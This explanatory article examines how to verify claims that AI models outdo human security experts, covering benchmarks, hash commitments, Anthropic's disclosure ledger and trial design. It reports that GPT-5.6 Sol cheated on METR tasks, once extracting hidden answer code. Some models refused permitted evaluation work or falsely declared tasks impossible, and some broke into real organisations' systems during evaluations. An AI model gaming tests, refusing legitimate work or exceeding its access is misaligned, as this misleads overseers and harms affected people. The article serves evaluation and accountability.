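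The case is much weaker for exploits. Fort himself wrote that Mythos Preview stands apart in devising new ways to exploit a flaw. According to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, did not gain full control with any of ExploitBench's 41 browser bugs, while the strongest models in that comparison did so with about 20 on average.

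Both companies gain from their side of the argument. AISLE's product can use any company's model, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters most, while Anthropic sells access to the model. The rivalry is open. In a count of recent FreeBSD security notices, AISLE credited itself and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini with three each, then remarked that it would be winning if it excluded one of his that slightly predated the period.

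Neither company has published a comparison that would settle this. It would have Mythos Preview and a small model search the same program with the same scaffold and budget, and independent reviewers would check every report. On current evidence, small models can find many of the simpler bugs if the scaffold is good and somebody filters the results. There is little reason yet to think they match Mythos Preview on the subtlest bugs.

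### Refusals and safeguards

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. In the university trial, two agents found nothing because they refused to take part. The UK AI Security Institute saw the same problem when it examined 6,390 transcripts, the full records of what agents wrote and did. The transcripts came from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 CTFs.

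One of the models refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. It often repeated an apology for hundreds of messages, entering it in the tool for submitting flags. The institute couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

How much refusals lower a score depends on how they are distributed. A model that solves half of the tasks it attempts but refuses 30% of the time would have a measured success rate of 35% instead of 50%. If the refusals were random, ten attempts at each task would almost remove the problem, because the chance of ten refusals in a row is about six in a million. If the model refused the same 30% of tasks every time, it would score nothing on them however often the tester tried.

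Other models stopped working on the task without openly refusing it. They produced statements that the task was impossible, requests for help, or instructions for the user, with no further tool use. These cases are harder to classify because the model may have been reluctant, confused by the scaffold, or unable to find another approach.

Some refusals come from the developer's safeguards rather than from the model. In 31% of one model's transcripts, the institute found a warning that the request might break the developer's usage policy. Developers sometimes give testers a version with fewer restrictions. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version it called "railfree".

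A score from the released version shows what an ordinary customer can do with the model, while a score from a less restricted version better reflects its underlying ability. Anyone who claims that a model surpasses experts should therefore name the version tested and the safeguards that were active. Otherwise a company could quote the less restricted version's score to show the model's power and the released version's score to show its safety, and a reader might think both scores came from the same version.

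### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR wanted to use its usual software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

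METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if the tester discards them, and 70% if they count as successes. A change of that size on the longest tasks can move METR's time-horizon estimate by days of human work.

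The usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting them as successes is too generous, because it credits the model with tasks it might otherwise have failed. The two rules therefore give a lower and an upper limit on how well the model would have done without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

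METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of every model METR had measured. A headline that gave any one of these numbers alone would mislead readers.

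A better solution is to fix the test environment and rerun the affected tasks. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so testers should state the rules clearly before deciding a model has broken them.

Cheating is harder to distinguish from skill in security tests, because finding an unexpected way in is what the tests are supposed to measure. An agent that discovers an unplanned flaw in a target network has done what a good attacker would do, while one that reads the flag from the grading software has not. The scoring rule can also change the gap between models. On ExploitGym, Cheng and colleagues report 15 successes for Opus 4.6 through the intended bug and 36 by any route. Mythos Preview had about ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6 when only the intended bug counted, but only about six times as many when any route counted.

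### What testers learn from transcripts

A model can score zero because it lacked the skill, refused, ran into a broken tool or had poor instructions. It can also succeed without solving the task, by finding the answer somewhere it shouldn't have. Testers can often tell what happened by reading the transcript.

The UK AI Security Institute began by reading in full a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, which gave its researchers ideas about what to look for. They then measured the length of every transcript, counted how often each model used each tool, searched for phrases typical of refusals, and had another language model label messages from a smaller set. The apologetic model stood out because it had called the flag-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

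The institute also found that three models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for them to use one in every message. Two others barely used extended reasoning, even though the testers had set it to "high". Both behaviors are signs of poor elicitation, so a different prompt or setting might have raised the score.

Correcting for such problems can change a result considerably. Here is an invented set of 100 attempts by one model:

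| What the transcript shows | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Solved the task properly | 35 |
| Copied the answer from the test environment | 5 |
| Refused | 15 |
| Stopped by a broken tool | 10 |
| Worked properly and failed | 35 |

The automatic score is 40%. If the tester treats the copied answers as failures, it falls to 35%. If she keeps only the 70 attempts in which the model worked properly, it rises to 50%. An expert who solves 45% of the same tasks would be ahead of the model on the first two scores and behind it on the third. The third score is the best guide to skill if the tasks she left out were no harder than the rest, but it is too high if the model tends to refuse the hardest ones.

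A tester can't always tell from a transcript whether an agent lacks an ability or the prompt and scaffold failed to draw it out. An agent that tries the same failed command 50 times may not know what else to do, or it may have lost its notes because the scaffold's memory is bad. The institute acknowledged that its analysis didn't show which problems a different prompt or scaffold would fix. To find out, a tester has to change one thing and run the task again. If the agent then succeeds with a hint about the bug's location, the model could exploit the bug but couldn't find it. If it still fails with the hint and working tools, inability is the more likely explanation.

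Testers also need to read successful attempts, which is easy to neglect when the score is already good. A tester who investigates only failures will find only reasons to raise the score. ExploitBench, for example, scans its transcripts for cheating.

Faulty tools can also hold back the human experts, as their browsers did with the old server in the university trial, so the experts' work needs the same attention. Correcting only the model's score for broken tools would bias the comparison towards the model.

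## How outsiders can check a claim

Only someone with the transcripts can make these corrections, and for the April searches only Anthropic had them. Outsiders couldn't inspect most of the bugs either. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic had also restricted the model to its partners and a few testers, so almost nobody else could repeat the searches. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

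Readers could check a few results straight away, including the patched bugs in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD and two exploits for old Linux flaws. For the Linux exploits, the team gave the model a list of 100 known kernel vulnerabilities. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half. The team wrote up the two it thought best showed the model's ability. An expert can tell from these accounts that the model did something difficult, but not how often it does so. The public examples also weren't a random sample of the model's findings, because Anthropic could describe only flaws that somebody had already fixed.

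### Publishing a hash first

To let readers check more of the findings later, Anthropic published 15 hashes, seven of vulnerability reports and eight of demonstrations. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. A developer can use this to commit to a document without revealing it:

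1. The developer writes the document and computes its hash.
2. It publishes the hash and keeps the document secret.
3. Once there is a fix for the flaw, it releases the document.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the released document and compare it with the published one. If they match, the developer had this exact document when it published the hash.

The method works only if nobody can find two documents with the same hash. Otherwise a dishonest developer could prepare two reports and decide later which to release. Finding such a pair for SHA-3-224, the function Anthropic used in April, would take about 2^112 attempts, or around 160 million years at a billion billion attempts a second.

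The document must also be hard to guess. If it contained only the name of one of a program's 10,000 files, an outsider could hash all 10,000 names and see which one matched. A full vulnerability report is too long to guess, and adding a long random number makes a short document hard to guess too.

The blog Kalzumeus advises checking a file against a hash posted where nobody can edit it. Anthropic put the April hashes on its own website and edited the post two days later to update the author list. There is no sign that it changed a hash, but a reader needs an independent copy to rule that out. Public mailing lists are one place to keep such copies. The day after Anthropic launched its disclosure dashboard in May, Alan Coopersmith posted its figures to a security mailing list, including the total of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. Anthropic can't change that copy when it updates the dashboard.

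### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves only that the developer had the document by a certain date. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the files "could be empty", since a hash doesn't show whether a file contains a real bug report. Someone has to read the report and run the demonstration to find out whether the bug is real, and then judge how severe it is. Even the report may not show whether an expert helped the model or how many runs it needed to succeed.

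A developer can also cheat by committing to many documents and opening only the good ones. Suppose it publishes the hashes of 1,000 guesses about which files contain serious flaws. A year later, it opens the ten that were right and says nothing about the other 990. Readers can prevent this by insisting on a full list of hashes and a promise to open all of them.

Anthropic promised to reveal the contents behind all 15 hashes, each within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the affected party. On 17 July, 101 days after the post appeared, it had revealed none of them. That didn't break the promise, because even if Anthropic had reported every flaw on 7 April, the day the post appeared, it would have had until 20 August, and it was still reporting some of them. The post doesn't give the dates of the reports, so outsiders can't work out each deadline.

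Some of the flaws may have become public in other ways. For example, one hash is for a document about a flaw in virtual machine software written in a language meant to prevent memory errors. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has since fixed a flaw in its virtual machine software Firecracker and thanked Anthropic for reporting it (AWS, 2026). The descriptions are similar, but only the document behind the hash could confirm that they refer to the same flaw.

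### The disclosure ledger

Since May, Anthropic has also kept a much larger public ledger of hashes, which it says had 7,349 entries by 2 November. The ledger uses a different hash function, SHA-3-512, so readers can't look up the April hashes in it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields in each committed document, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a hash of the demonstration file.

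The ledger's fields don't include which model found the flaw, how many runs it took, what the runs cost or what help people gave. The ledger covers bugs found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so even if Anthropic opened every entry, a reader couldn't tell which ones Mythos Preview found. Adding these details would take little effort and would make the ledger far more useful for judging the April claim.

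Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than when it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date the hash appeared in public.

Anthropic reported a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Its *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) dates both the report to the maintainer and the hash commitment to 26 March, and the patch to 8 April. Anthropic didn't publish the ledger containing the hash until 22 May, so the hash can't prove that Anthropic knew about the flaw before the fix was out. On 1 December, nobody outside Anthropic could recompute the hash either, because the company was withholding the document, which refers to other undisclosed findings. The maintainer can provide much better evidence here, since it can check when the report arrived. wolfSSL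 has published its own account of how Mythos Preview helped to harden its code.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in September that the ledger listed far fewer fixes than the dashboard. He also noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates more findings than maintainers had fixed, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that a high proportion of its reports were valid.

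It is fair to criticize the mismatch in the totals, because outsiders can't check the larger number. The withdrawals are weaker evidence, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits a report, which changes the hash. If an entry is withdrawn before publication, readers see only its hash and commitment date, so they can't tell whether the report was a false alarm or only had a sentence corrected.

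Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, which is evidence that others found some of the bugs first. In June, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. The ledger's many duplicates don't show that others found the bugs first, because Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug.

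### Who controls each kind of check

Outsiders can also test the model before its release, ask maintainers about the bugs, repeat the work once the model is available, or run a trial against human experts. The developer keeps a different amount of control in each case:

| Kind of check | Who grants access | Who decides the model version and safeguards | Who sets the budget | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
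| Testing before release | Developer | Developer | Tester, within the access it receives | Tester, within any terms it has agreed |
| Confirmation by maintainers | Nobody, as the maintainer only needs the report | Developer | Developer | Maintainer, usually after a fix |
| Replication after release | Developer, or nobody if the model is open-weight | Developer, unless the model is open-weight | Replicator | Replicator |
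| Human trial by a third party | Owner of the target, and the developer if the model is restricted | Organiser, from the versions available | Organiser | Organiser, usually after the owner fixes the flaws |

#### Testing before release

Anthropic names AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, among the outside organisations that have tested its models. AISI's results are especially credible because it uses private tasks that developers can't train on and publishes failures as well as successes. But it depends on developers for access to their models. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview because Anthropic supplied one, and customers may eventually use yet another version.

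Some other outside evidence is only partly independent. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, ran its own models on both, and cited them in the same May post as evidence of Mythos Preview's strength. The scores may still be correct, but two benchmarks that both had the developer's support are weaker confirmation than two from teams working without it.

#### Confirmation by maintainers

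Maintainers can check a bug without access to the model, and they know how people use their software. AWS, for instance, could say that the Firecracker flaw affected only users who had switched on an optional feature.

Outside reviewers also tend to rate bugs as less severe than Claude does. By November, the security firms that Anthropic engaged had agreed with Claude's exact rating for 88% of 1,868 findings, but they agreed on only 170 of the 302 that Claude had called critical. Garrity reports that, among the findings maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The two samples are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic attributes the lower ratings to many projects having their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't see. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to prefer the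 maintainer's rating when judging how much a bug matters.

Maintainers usually can't tell which model found a bug or how much a person helped. FreeBSD's notice about the 17-year-old flaw credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" and doesn't name the model. The blog flyingpenguin argued that the bug was found before Mythos Preview. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), Carlini then wrote to the blog to say that he had used Mythos Preview, and that he had written the scaffold and built the FreeBSD environment. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but FreeBSD can't confirm his account from the bug report.

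#### Replication after release

Once a model is available, anyone can try to repeat a result, but a cheap attempt may fail even if the original claim was true. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it again. At April's average price, those runs would cost nearly $60,000. A critic who made 50 runs and found nothing would have very little evidence against the claim.

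A successful replication can also mislead, because advisories and news articles now describe the famous bugs from April, and a model trained after publication may have learned about them in training. To rule this out, replicators need either the original model or new bugs. They also need a version of the model whose safeguards allow the work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions, but Anthropic decides who gets approval.

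AISLE's work with smaller models, which Schneier on Security treats as a replication of many of Anthropic's examples, replicated only part of the task because AISLE first isolated the faulty code. To repeat the whole search, an outsider would need Anthropic's exact prompts, file rankings and scaffold as well as the model.

#### Human trials

The university researchers who compared ARTEMIS with ten professionals used released models, so they needed the university's permission but not a developer's invitation. A trial of a restricted model would need both. The organiser should have a written right to publish the result whatever it is, because a developer has a reason to keep it private if its model loses.

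Partners who already use a restricted model may face limits on what they can say. Tech Brew reports that US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no entity should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He was concerned about safety, but such restrictions could also prevent a partner from saying that it found the model disappointing.

### How access changed in 2026

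Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models from 23 July, after some of the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It later resumed the external evaluations. The halt was a sensible precaution, but it meant that outsiders lost a way to check the company's claims just after learning of the break-ins, which gave them good reason to check.

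On 12 September Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work within the company. OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see what hashes and bug reports leave out, such as failed runs, full transcripts and the help that researchers gave. They could also check that a published score came from the model named in the announcement.

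Evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for access to its computers and perhaps for permission to publish. A company's promise to embed evaluators is therefore weaker evidence than a report those evaluators have signed. In the report, they should state which versions and records they saw, what the company refused to show them, and whether it could change or delay the text.

Ordinary outside testing was taking place by December 1, when AISI published its Zero Energy results for three OpenAI models. The results show that a government body could test some of the newest models on a target it had designed, but not whether either company had carried out its promise about embedded evaluators.

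### A comparison that outsiders could check

An independent organiser who wants to test whether a model surpasses browser-security specialists at finding vulnerabilities can publish the rules before anyone starts. These would state which kinds of flaw count, how many points each earns, how long the experts have, and which model version and scaffold will compete. A ranking can depend on how flaws are weighted, as ARTEMIS's second place did, so fixing the points in advance prevents anyone from later choosing the weighting that gives the most impressive result.

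The organiser can use hashes for anything that must stay secret until the end. If she plants flaws in the code, she adds a random number to her list of them, so that nobody can guess the list from its hash, and publishes the hash. Each side also submits a hash of its findings when time runs out. Afterwards, everyone can check that she didn't change the list and that neither side added a bug after seeing the other's results.

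She also needs a rule for recruiting the experts. She could list everyone whom a major browser vendor has credited with finding at least two high-severity bugs in the past two years, then invite them in random order until 20 accept. She should publish the number who decline, because if 60 people refuse before 20 accept, the sample may be missing those who are too busy or too well paid to take part. Twenty experts would be too few to support a claim about the top 1% of the profession, but enough for a useful comparison with typical specialists.

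The experts and the model should search the same code, which neither has seen before. A company could lend a private program, or the organiser could commission a new one. Every expert and every agent run should get a separate frozen copy of the code, so nobody can benefit from another participant's work. They should also get the same documentation and hints, including any list of promising files given to the model. A further group of experts could use the model, to test whether human help improves its results.

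The judges shouldn't know who wrote which report. A model's prose can be easy to recognise, so the organiser can have the experts and the model fill in the same short form. The organiser can then test the blinding by asking the judges to guess whether an expert or the model wrote each report. With 30 reports from experts and 30 from the model, a judge guessing at random would be right about 30 times. If a judge is right 38 times or more, which would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, the blinding has probably failed.

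At the end, the organiser publishes every attempt, including those by experts who found nothing and agent runs that crashed. She reports the tokens, dollars and hours used, and the time engineers spent on the scaffold. She should publish a line for each finding, not just totals, so that readers can check the kind of sums that Garrity couldn't reconcile in Anthropic's ledger.

The list also has to show who found each bug, so that readers can count the bugs both sides found, estimate how many both missed, and see how serious the ones found only by the experts were.

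### Cost, disclosure and containment

A large developer or a government could afford such a trial. If 20 experts each work 40 hours at $100 an hour, they cost $80,000. Twenty agent runs with the same budget of $4,000 each cost another $80,000. Judging could cost as much as both searches together. If each of the 40 participants submits 20 reports and two judges spend an hour on each report, judging takes 1,600 hours and costs $160,000 at the same rate. An hour is probably realistic, given that the curl team needed several hours to check five reports. Many reports would describe the same bug, which reduces the work, but somebody still has to decide that they match.

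A limit on the number of reports would keep the judging manageable and discourage either side from submitting every suspicion. The organiser could ask each side for a ranked list and judge only the first 20 findings. Participants would then have to decide which findings they trust most, as they would when reporting to a busy maintainer.

If the trial uses real software, the organiser has to report any new vulnerabilities and give the owner time to fix them. Under the April deadlines, the details might stay private for four and a half months. She can publish the scores and hashes immediately and the reports later. She should also get the owner's agreement beforehand, because some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. A company with paid engineers would be a better host. Anthropic reported that customers using its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities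 in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. Software written for the trial avoids these problems, but its flaws may be less realistic.

The July incidents showed that the agents must not be able to reach real systems. But isolating them while the experts search the web would be unfair. Giving both sides the same offline library of manuals and research papers would solve most of this problem.

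A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the isolated test machine still needs one connection to the developer, and the secret code passes through it. The developer might keep that code or train its next model on it. The organiser therefore needs either an enforceable agreement about the data or a new program for every trial.

### Evidence for each part of the claim

| Part of the claim | Evidence needed | Who could supply it |
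|---|---|---|
| The tasks | A list of programs, kinds of flaw and hints, fixed before the search | The organiser of a new trial; for the April searches, only Anthropic |
| The humans | Scores on the same tasks for experts recruited by a published rule, including how many declined | A third-party organiser, using browser vendors' records to identify specialists |
| The resources | The model version, safeguards, scaffold, human help and cost of every run, with the hours the experts worked | An embedded evaluator for past searches; the organiser for a new trial |
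| What was counted | Opened reports with working demonstrations, false alarms, duplicates and an independent severity rating | Maintainers for real software; blinded judges for a trial |
| How far the result applies | The same comparison on other kinds of software, repeated by a different team | AISI, CAISI or university researchers, with permission from the owners of closed systems |
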